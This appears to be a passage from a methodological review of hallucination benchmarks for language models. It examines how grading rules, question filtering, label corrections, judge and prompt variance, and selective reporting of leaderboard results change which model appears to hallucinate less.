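To measure this, Hasan and Lwowski stored the responses of five open models and changed only how the grader handled unreadable ones. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Llama 3.2 11B scored 74.1% when the grader picked the closest option and 52.2% when it marked those responses wrong. Pixtral 12B scored 65.6% and 44.4%. The other three models always replied with a clear letter, so their scores did not change. A model that always gave a clear letter and scored 60% would rank 14 points below Llama under the first rule but above it under the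 second. The effect was smaller on the other benchmarks they measured, at most 9 points.

Human readers then examined 110 of the unclear MMAD responses without seeing the right answers or the graders' verdicts. They found that the models committed to an option in only 23% of the responses and gave the correct one in 17%. The closest-option rule marked 72% correct. Marking all these responses wrong would mis-score the 17%, but the resulting score would be much closer to the readers' figure. Hasan and Lwowski found that the least harmful rule varies by model, and they recommend reporting the share of unreadable responses and the results under at least two rules.

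Even when a response is readable, its score can depend on how the grading script extracts the answer. Reasoning models often mention several options before settling on one. MMAD was released with 13 versions of its grading script, of which 11 keep the last letter the model mentions and two keep the first. The choice between first and last changed one reasoning model's accuracy by 9.5 points.

These are accuracy results from small models, and a language model judging a hallucination benchmark is unlikely to mistake "the object is a nail" for "yes". But the judge's instructions have to cover unclear answers. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tell the judge to treat an empty response as an abstention, so a technical fault lowers a model's hallucination rate. They treat a hedged guess the same way. In one of their sample responses, the model answers that it doesn't know who devised a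 certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the response gets no points, and it would presumably have lost none if both names had been wrong.

In another example, the reference answer is software version 1.5.0 and the model replies "1.5". Under the instructions, this reply is correct but incomplete and counts as incorrect, while "25" for 24.8 counts as partially correct. The distinction is defensible because a version number has to be exact, but another team could easily have graded these answers differently.

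The rule for recognising abstentions can matter as much as the penalty for errors. Moon compared a judge model with a simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program 1%. Evidence can help the analyst choose between the two methods. On a random sample of 240 replies, the judge matched carefully checked labels 97% of the time and the program 84%.

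### Costs of error and arbitrary conventions

Some scoring rules disagree because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. An analyst can reasonably deduct half a point for the first and 9 points for the second. If the two penalties put different models first, each result is useful for its own kind of question, and averaging them would not help users with either kind.

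Different denominators also suit different purposes. Errors per question suits someone choosing a product, while errors per answer suits someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have been given. Errors per missed question is most useful to a developer studying how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but when two models differ widely in accuracy, it is a poor basis for telling the public which one hallucinates less.

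A general leaderboard isn't designed for a particular user, so its penalty for wrong answers is partly arbitrary. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how large either gap should be. Any positive penalty fits this ranking, but accuracy alone doesn't, because it scores wrong answers and abstentions the same. AA-Omniscience deducts a full point for a wrong answer. *KGHaluBench* gives an abstention one point out of three, which creates roughly the same incentive as deducting half a point for a wrong answer. Neither choice is better supported than the other, and among current models, Carbon ranks first with the full-point deduction, while there is no clear winner with the half-point one.

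Fallback rules (such as picking an option at random), the treatment of empty responses and the choice between the first and last letter are arbitrary in a stronger sense, because they do not reflect anything users care about. If human readers find that one rule is more accurate, the analyst should use it. Otherwise, the claim should hold under every reasonable rule. The scoring of partial answers is only partly arbitrary in this sense. The precision an answer needs depends on its use, but the line between "partially correct" and "incorrect" is often only a convention.

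A benchmark operator could avoid much of the argument over scoring by publishing the shares of correct, incorrect, partial and abstained answers for every model. Readers can work out the correct and incorrect shares from the figures Artificial Analysis publishes, but they cannot separate partial answers from abstentions.

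## The choice of questions and reference answers

Every scoring rule takes the questions and their reference answers as given, but people chose those too. People who build benchmarks drop some questions without knowing in advance which way the result will move, as a researcher does when removing duplicate records. They drop others based on how models answered them, which can largely decide the result, just as it would if a researcher comparing two drugs removed the patients who recovered on one of them.

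### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Each question is supposed to have one indisputable answer, and a judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions are hard because the researchers looked for ones GPT-4 would fail.

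Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong reference answers in the set and a great deal of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut the set to 1,000 questions and reported the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each stage:

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
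|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove sources whose publishers restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, other than for numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
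| Resolve conflicting sources for numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numeric answers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. With c for the share of correct answers and i for the share of incorrect ones, it is

F1 = 2c/(1 + c + i)

multiplied by 100. F1 gives a little credit for abstaining. Answering one more question raises it only if the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model with an F1 of 50 gains from any guess with more than a 25% chance.

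Gemini 2.5 Pro finished half a point above where it started, but its score ranged from 54.0 to 58.4 along the way.

Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions, but only 145 of these removals were corrections, made because a question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted. They removed half of the 3,326 because the questions shared a source with another question or closely resembled one, 809 because of the publishers' restrictions, 637 for balance, and 73 because they were too easy.

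### What the revised grader accepts

Haas and colleagues also rewrote the judge's instructions. To find the weak points, they had the judge grade each response ten times at a high temperature, and then they read the responses whose grades varied most.

The old instructions required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. The new ones allow any number within a range stored with the answer. Counts up to 50 must still be exact, but the tolerance is about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions by 1.9 points, or about 20 more correct answers.

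Accepting 8,333 is easy to defend when the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282. But a stricter analyst could reasonably object when a question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 and the new grader accepts any figure within about 105,000 of the reference answer.

The judge now also ignores information beyond the direct answer and has more examples of evasive responses that count as not attempted. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted, as in AA-Omniscience.

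### Which models changed places

Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both sets, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The original scores below come from subtracting the published changes. The last column is the share of all questions that the model attempted minus the share it answered correctly.

| Model | F1, original | F1, Verified | Wrong, of all Verified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | 43.6% |
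| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | 73.5% |

Only two of the 78 pairs of models changed order between the original set and the new one, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.95. Claude Opus 4 fell behind DeepSeek R1, but the two had been nearly tied before. Claude Sonnet 4 led o4-mini by 2.6 points on the original set and trailed it by 4.7 on the new one. Those gaps slightly exceed their margins of error, roughly 2 and 4 points respectively, so this change is harder to attribute to chance.

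Neither swap is much evidence about how often the models hallucinate. Sonnet 4 gave wrong answers to 21% of the SimpleQA Verified questions and o4-mini to 74%, a gap that no plausible change of questions would close. The gap doesn't show in their F1 scores because Sonnet declined two thirds of the questions and got few right. At the top of the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 on F1, but the two gave wrong answers equally often. Gemini's lead comes from extra correct answers, so it isn't evidence that Gemini hallucinates less.

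### Choosing questions that a model got wrong

At several stages, Haas and colleagues had to choose which questions in a group to keep, and they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This keeps a benchmark difficult but puts those three models, and perhaps related ones, at a disadvantage.

In a hypothetical example, three models each answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. A second model from the same company as Model A shares many of its knowledge gaps, so it correctly answers only 150 of the 500 questions that A missed. Model B, which is unrelated to either, correctly answers 250 of them.

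| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 500 that A missed | Those 500 plus 250 that A got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| A's relative | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The models have equal knowledge, but either filter makes B look best. The last column is closer to what happened with SimpleQA Verified, where the filter was a preference and not a strict rule. If A's answers vary between runs, its score will recover somewhat on a fresh run, because some of its misses were due to chance. A fresh run of A won't improve its relative's score, because the relative's losses come from gaps in knowledge that it shares with A.

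The real results partly fit this pattern. GPT-4o, one of the three filter models, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of another filter model, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. These were the only statistically significant losses among the 13 models. DeepSeek R1, whose developer had no model in the filter, gained 1.4 points. A tendency to abstain doesn't explain the Claude models' losses, because GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano also abstained on more than half of the questions and both gained slightly.

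But among other models related to the filter models, OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 all gained, and Google's three models moved by 1.4 points or less. The corrections and the rebalancing also changed the set, and Haas and colleagues report scores by stage for only one model, so we can't tell how much of the Claude models' loss came from the filter. Scores by stage for all 13 models would have done much to settle this.

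Removing questions that every tested model gets right is much safer. Each model loses the same number of correct answers, so their order on accuracy or net score can't change, and their errors per missed question stay the same. The final cut in SimpleQA Verified removed 73 questions that the three filter models had all solved, whether or not other models had. The filter models lost credit for all 73, while any other model lost credit only for the ones it had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 58.4 to 55.6 suggests that it had solved nearly all of them and so gained almost no advantage over the filter models from this cut.

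Question sets produced by the same process can give very similar results. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the particular draw of questions matters little in that benchmark, and it gives no sign that models had memorised the public questions. The comparison can't reveal a bias in how the operator writes and filters questions, because both sets would share it.

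### Vectara's new documents

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the documents behind its summarisation leaderboard. The company said models had clustered at the top, so the old set no longer separated them well. The old set had 1,000 short documents, mostly news. The new one has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them complex texts such as technical manuals.

Some models changed places on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* when its documents changed. On the old documents, in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a hallucination rate of 2.4% and Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 2.9%, which put Flash-Lite 44th. On the new documents, Flash-Lite's rate is 3.3%, the lowest of the models that summarised at least 95% of the articles, while GPT-OSS-120B's is above 10%.

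GPT-5 probably fell behind Flash-Lite on the new set too. At its "high" reasoning setting, its hallucination rate was 1.4% on the old set, and Vectara reports more than 10% for GPT-5 on the new one. However, the announcement doesn't give the reasoning setting for the new result, and at "minimal" GPT-5 was already behind Flash-Lite on the old set, with 4.9%.

The documents may not account for all of this, because Vectara changed the prompt at the same time. The new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the original's length, forbids inference and includes instructions for declining. Vectara also changed how it treats refusals. It used to calculate every model's rate on the 831 documents that all of them had summarised. It now uses whichever articles each model summarised, so a model that declines difficult articles is scored on an easier set than other models. The minimum answer rate of 95% limits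 this advantage but doesn't remove it. Running the new prompt on the old documents would show how much each change contributed.

Even if the documents explain the whole difference, the new ranking does not prove the old one wrong, because a model can be better at summarising short news stories than technical manuals. Vectara chose the new set to separate the models, so the gaps between them are probably larger than they would be on routine documents.

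### Correcting the labels of an image benchmark

POPE, a widely used benchmark for models that read images, tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not there. It asks questions such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" about 500 photographs and takes its reference answers from the MSCOCO dataset. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all the images. Among questions with the reference answer "yes", 9.3% were labeled wrongly and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those with the answer "no". Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and regraded 17 models.

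POPE's main score is also called F1, but here it combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. The table shows averages over POPE's three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The last two columns show the share of absent objects that the model claimed to see.

| Model | F1, old labels | F1, new labels | False "yes", old labels | False "yes", new labels |
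|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 4.3% | 3.9% |

Of the 136 pairs of models, 66 changed order between the two F1 rankings (τ = 0.03), about as many as if the rankings were unrelated. About 140 of the 1,500 questions with the old label "yes" named an object that wasn't in the image, so the old labels favored models that readily answer "yes". InternVL2.5-78B correctly answered "no" to many of these questions and lost points for it. The old scores were also within 5 points of each other, so a modest bias was enough to change the models' order.

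The relabelling changed the ranking of models by false "yes" answers much less than the ranking by the benchmark's headline score, with only 4 of the 136 pairs changing order (τ = 0.94). False "yes" answers are the hallucinations that POPE was built to detect, and on that measure InternVL2.5-78B was already far ahead of InternVL2.5-26B under the old labels.

Two other results suggest that faulty labels don't always distort a comparison. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, checked a sample of POPE's questions and found 84% of them valid, close to the 85% that the relabelling implies. POPE scores still correlated at 0.96 with human judgments across 20 versions of nine models, presumably because those models differed widely in ability. *SpecLook* (2026) introduced a method that lets image-reading agents answer sooner, and regraded the same answers with the corrected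 labels. The method stayed ahead of its rivals, and on the hardest version of the benchmark its lead over the nearest one grew from 1.3 points to between 1.6 and 1.8. Of the 234 answers it had apparently got wrong after a single look at the image, 137 were right and 41 were to ambiguous questions.

### Whether corrections count as alternatives

A multiverse analysis should not treat the original and revised sets as equals where the revision fixes plain errors, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle". If a claim fails once the labels are correct, that is stronger evidence against it than if it fails under a defensible alternative. The claim that InternVL2.5-26B is the best of the 17 models on POPE fails with the corrected labels, so it was wrong and not just fragile.

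Revised benchmarks mix corrections with other choices. Balancing the topics of SimpleQA or keeping only its hardest questions, for example, doesn't correct any errors. Some decisions about labels are also matters of opinion. Neuhaus and Hein dropped questions that depend on whether a teddy bear is a "bear", but another team could have written a definition and kept them. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already produced its own corrected version of POPE, which left out cases such as a table with a bag on it that might or might not be a dining table.

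The way people look for errors can also introduce bias. If they check only the questions that one company's model got wrong, they will mostly find mistakes that lowered that model's score. Neuhaus and Hein avoided this by relabelling every image. Haas and colleagues found conflicts partly by using models that search the web, which is cheaper but could miss errors that those models share.

An analyst can fix the clear errors first, then vary whether to remove near-duplicates, balance the question set and apply the difficulty filter, and how wide a range to accept for numbers. None of this requires new answers from the models. Haas and colleagues could recalculate all 13 scores at every stage from the responses to the original 4,326 questions, regrading only the responses whose reference answers had changed.

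## Combined uncertainty and selective reporting

A published margin of error usually accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not for variation due to the prompt, the judge and the analyst's other choices. Variance decomposition measures all these sources of variation on one scale. An evaluator runs every combination of several questions, prompts and judges, repeats each one, and estimates how much of the spread in the results comes from each source. The evaluator can then calculate a margin of error that covers them all and see which change to the test would narrow it most. The method comes from educational and psychological testing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapted it to language models under the name Total Evaluation Error.

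### Adding up the sources of error

In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

Var = item/N + prompt/V + judge/M + (item × judge)/(N M) + residual/(N V M R)

for N questions, V prompts, M judges and R runs of each combination. The numerators are variances:

- **Item** is how much the questions differ in difficulty.
- **Prompt** is how far a change of wording shifts the average over all questions.
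- **Judge** is how much the judges differ in overall strictness.
- **Item × judge** is how much the judges disagree about particular answers, after allowing for their overall strictness.
- **Residual** is everything else, including randomness in the answers and verdicts.

The full formula has more terms, such as one for prompts that suit some questions better than others. The square root of the total is the standard error, and 1.96 times that is the margin of a 95% interval.

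Suppose a model's hallucination rate is about 20%, a new prompt typically shifts it by 2 points and a new judge by 3. The prompt and judge variances are then 4 and 9. Let the item variance be 700, item × judge 300 and the residual 600. (These three add up to 1,600, the variance of a yes-or-no verdict at a rate of 20%.)

| Design | Verdicts needed | Margin from the usual formula | Margin from all five terms |
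|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one prompt, one judge | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±7.5 points |
| 10,000 questions, one prompt, one judge | 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±7.1 |
| 1,000 questions run ten times | 10,000 | ±2.0 | ±7.3 |
| 1,000 questions, three prompts, three judges | 9,000 | ±1.8 | ±4.5 |

With 10,000 questions, the item, item × judge and residual terms add up to only 0.16. The prompt and judge terms remain 4 and 9 because the formula doesn't divide them by N. Even with unlimited questions, the margin would be 7.1 points.

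Adding questions therefore makes the usual interval more misleading. The interval should contain the average over all prompts and judges 95% of the time. In this example, it would do so 48% of the time with 1,000 questions and 17% with 10,000.

Messing found a milder version of this in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. He had three judge models score 4,676 of these comparisons under five prompts. With 100 comparisons, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all 15 judge-prompt combinations reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time.

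### Where the variance came from

In one test, Messing used 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, which paid his salary for this work. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled responses as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats, for 50,760 calls in all. The judges' disagreement over particular items accounted for 44% of the variance of a single verdict, residual noise for 28%, and differences between items for 18%. Prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

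The shares are different for the average score, because the formula divides the item × judge term by 423 (141 × 3) but the judge term only by 3. In the November version of the paper, the choice of judges accounts for 44% of the variance of the average. Item × judge accounts for 17%, combinations of prompt and judge for 12%, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. (It is a coincidence that 44% appears twice.)

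The paper's supporting information omits the judge term because it treats the three judges as the only ones of interest. Under that assumption, the best improvement is to double the number of items, which reduces the variance by 39%. The main text instead recommends adding judges. Either approach can be right, depending on the claim. If a benchmark defines its score as the verdict of three named judges, their overall strictness is part of the definition, and the judge term can be left out. A claim that a model is safer or hallucinates less needs the term, because it is meant to hold beyond those three judges.

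Three judges are too few to estimate that term well. If judges' strictness follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the estimate.

Stronger judges may not help. Messing had nine judges label 24 of the items. Disagreement over particular items made up 61% of the variance for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24% for the original three judges and 28% for three open models. He concludes that frontier judges disagree more, but these percentages are shares of different totals, so the frontier judges' share could be larger just because their other sources of variance were smaller. The sample is also small.

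Messing also tested 200 questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, where a program compares the model's letter with the answer key and no judge is needed. Differences in difficulty made up 43% of the variance, and differences between models on particular questions made up 21%. The usual standard error was 57% smaller than the corrected one for a single setup. The supporting information compares coverage on three tasks, one of which was rating how conservative a text is:

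| Task | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 93% |
| Safety | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings | 49% | 93% |

An interval can thus be much too narrow in theory and still work in a given test, as on MMLU. But the test was lenient because Messing checked each interval against an average over the same items, so chance in which questions were selected could not make an interval miss. It is also uncertain how much the usual standard error understates the uncertainty on the other two tasks. According to the supporting information, it is 43% too low for safety and 41% too low for ideology, while the November abstract gives a range of 53% to 70%.

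One of the MMLU prompts omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded that prompt, and the remaining prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. If it had been included and the truncated responses marked wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70%. Excluding it was sensible, but an estimate of prompt variance depends on which prompts the evaluator allows.

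### What probably carries over to hallucination

None of these tasks is a hallucination benchmark. Questions with short reference answers are probably most like MMLU, with a large item term and a small judge term. In *HyperBrowseComp*, for example, changing the judge altered only about 1% of verdicts. The judge term may be much larger for hallucination rates than for accuracy, because the two judges on HalluLens differed widely over which responses were wrong and which were abstentions. The prompt term may also be larger, because Messing's prompts were paraphrases, which should change a model's behaviour much less than inviting it to say "I don't know".

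Summaries and other open-ended answers are probably more like the safety task. In Vectara's three-way test, o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 6% under one judge and 18% under another. If an evaluator grades such answers with a single judge, the choice of judge will probably affect the result more than the number of documents does.

### The error in a difference between two models

A comparison between two models is less uncertain than the five-term formula implies, because shifts that affect both models equally cancel out. Messing therefore drops the prompt term when ranking models. But the evaluator still has to estimate how much more a prompt or judge affects one model than the other, which requires running several models with the same prompts and judges. GPT-5 mini, for instance, responded much more strongly to an invitation to abstain than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did. Messing's framework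 doesn't yet include a term for judges that favour particular models.

He gives an estimate for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 computing tasks. Each agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Across 17 models and six harnesses, the effects specific to a pairing of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points, from this source alone. That adds a margin of 9.7 points, which testing on more tasks would not reduce.

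The leaderboard's own intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing includes variation from the harness, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs. The wider intervals are necessary only for a general claim that one model is the better agent.

### Publishing the best of several attempts

All these margins assume that the evaluator chose a setup without seeing its result. If she tries K equally good setups and publishes the best, the expected gain is

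gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results across setups, and each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. In the invented example, changing the prompt and judge on the same 1,000 questions gives a σ of about 3.7 points. The best of ten setups would therefore have a rate of about 14% instead of 20% for the same model. The usual margin around the 14% would be about 2 points, because its formula doesn't account for the nine discarded results.

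Messing estimated the gain for a developer who submits 27 variants to Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score. He compared voting by humans with judging by language models. The scores are Elo ratings, on which a 56-point lead means winning about 58% of direct comparisons, not counting ties.

| Who picks the better answer | Gain on the 4,676 comparisons | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
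|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| One judge, five prompts | 46 | – |
| Three judges, one prompt | 46 | – |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

With ten variants instead of 27, the formula gives a gain of about 43 points for one judge and one prompt, and 25 for three judges and five prompts, so most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The last column uses the median number of votes models had when they launched on the live leaderboard. More votes nearly eliminate the gain under human voting, but not under a single judge and prompt, because those errors don't shrink with more data.

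### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of such testing involves Meta. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Chatbot Arena data from January to March 2025. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none. Providers could see the scores and decide which to make public.

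Testing many variants can reveal one that people really prefer, which is ordinary product development, but it also favours variants that were lucky in their votes. To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

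LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. It added that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. According to The Decoder, it also defended pre-release testing as a legitimate way to find out which variant users prefer.

They are right about the noise, but a provider that can discard low scores benefits from it. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 11 points, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

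Nobody outside Meta and the site can calculate how much Llama 4 gained, because the private scores are not public. Luck alone may have added little if each variant received thousands of votes, since Messing projects a gain of 10 points with human voters in that case. In his discussion he attributes a gain of 56 points to the 27 variants, but that figure applies when a single judge model with a single prompt replaces the voters. Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are hard to use because they report about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 for 20 variants in another. They also had a stake in the dispute because they submitted models from Cohere, a competing developer.

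In a policy updated on 30 April 2026, Arena (2026), as the site is now called, requires providers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This prevents a provider from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but a provider could comply and still have chosen the model with the best score out of 27 it tested.

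A hallucination benchmark can limit the problem by keeping questions private. A developer could pick the variant that scores best on the public AA-Omniscience questions, but a variant that did well on them only by luck would have no advantage on the private ones.

Analysts can also be selective about which data they include. MIT News reported in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed the top model on one ranking platform. On another, which uses expert raters, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 evaluations. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely matter. The top two models must also have been almost tied. Many of the influential votes looked like users' mistakes, so an operator who decided which votes were mistakes after seeing the ranking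 could choose which model ranked first.

### Wrong conclusions from automatic labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, with five to seven prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

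This design closely resembles a hallucination comparison, where the two groups are the answers from models A and B and the judge labels each answer.

A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, compared with 50% with the smallest. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Even a task with an accuracy score (F1) of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time.

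Deliberate selection made almost any result possible. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, so a single odd result among them was enough to count. When the researchers used only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible for 70% of hypotheses. (Messing's supporting information wrongly describes the 68% as the share of significant effects that reverse. In a typical setup, between 4% and 16% did.)

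The 31% figure probably overstates the risk for current hallucination benchmarks, because the best model tested was GPT-4o and many of the tasks required interpretation. Errors were also most common near the significance threshold, but a close comparison between two leading models would fall near that threshold too.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
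| More questions | Writing, answering and grading them | Luck of the questions |
| Repeated runs | New answers and verdicts | Randomness in answers |
| Several judges | New verdicts on stored answers | Dependence on one judge |
| Several prompts | New answers and verdicts | Dependence on one wording |
| Fixing the setups in advance | Planning time | Selective reporting |
| Publishing all answers and verdicts | Little, unless the questions are private | Selective reporting and unchecked grading |
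| Checking a random sample by hand | Expert time | Errors shared by all the judges |

Messing estimates that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cuts the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. If question sampling were the only source of error, using nine times as many questions would cut the standard error by 67%. Extra prompts and judges are still a better use of the money when the choice of prompt and judge causes most of the error, because more questions would barely reduce it. In the Arena results, averaging over both prompts and judges reduced the gain from selection by 43%, compared with 18% for either alone.

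Averaging also made individual verdicts more accurate. When judges rated Arena answers on a five-point scale, averaging over prompts and judges raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When judges compared two answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

Adding judges usually takes the least extra work, since they can grade stored answers. Repeated runs soon stop being useful. In the safety test, adding five runs to the original eight would have reduced the variance by less than 0.1%.

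A small pilot can show where to spend the money. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, or about 450 calls with one judge. Estimating how much variance comes from the choice of judge requires several judges and proportionally more calls. For the ideology task, a pilot costing $16 identified the same main sources of variance as the full $75 run, though it underestimated the total variance by 26% for one of the two scoring methods. The pilot was a subset of the full run, so some agreement was inevitable.

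Choosing the setups in advance takes almost no effort. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every model, prompt and setting beforehand and reporting all the results, which a specification curve can display. Registering a single setup prevents an evaluator from reporting only the best of ten, but the result still depends on that one setup.

Publishing the answers and verdicts lets an outsider apply a different judge or scoring rule without paying for new answers. But it conflicts with keeping the questions private so that developers can't train later models on them. A benchmark's operator can compromise by publishing everything for some questions and giving outside auditors access to the rest.

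### Errors that every judge shares

Averaging results across setups reduces only the errors that differ between them. If every judge accepts the same false claim, or the reference answer is wrong, adding judges narrows the interval around an incorrect hallucination rate.

Messing compared averaged verdicts with those of nine human raters on 50 responses about state institutions, which judges had to classify as propaganda or not. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised accuracy from 76% to 80%. The judges matched the human majority on all of the items they disagreed on least, but on only 55% of those they disagreed on most, so an evaluator could send the disputed items to people first. But each group had only about 17 items, so the perfect score is weak evidence that judges are right when they agree.

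Sometimes an average of several judges is meaningless. When Messing's three judges compared pairs of texts on ideology, Claude Haiku picked the first text in 5% to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini in 55% to 71%. Their average, 34%, doesn't describe what the judges have in common. The evaluator then needs to find out why they disagree. Here, much of the disagreement probably came from a bias towards the text in a particular position.

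*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used a similar design to assess language models' ratings of classroom teaching. It distinguished error that depends on the developer's choice of model or prompt from error common to all the models and prompts tested. Averaging over models and prompts reduces only the first kind.

To correct a shared error, the evaluator needs information from outside the judges, such as human labels. In an invented example, a judge marks 12% of 2,000 answers as hallucinated, and experts check a random 200 of its verdicts. They find eight hallucinations that the judge missed and two false alarms. The judge's net undercount is 6 in 200, or 3 points, so the corrected rate is 15%. Baumann and colleagues tested more elaborate versions of this correction and found that they guard against finding false differences but make real ones easier to miss. In the example, the correction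 also widens the margin of error, from 1.4 points to about 3.4. Checking 800 answers instead of 200 would reduce it to about 2.1.

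## How often claims of fewer hallucinations survive reanalysis

Nobody seems to have published a many-analysts study of a hallucination benchmark, in which independent teams would each use the same answers to work out which model hallucinates less. Short searches in late 2026 found only many-analysts work on other subjects, including the experiment with AI agents by Bertran and colleagues.

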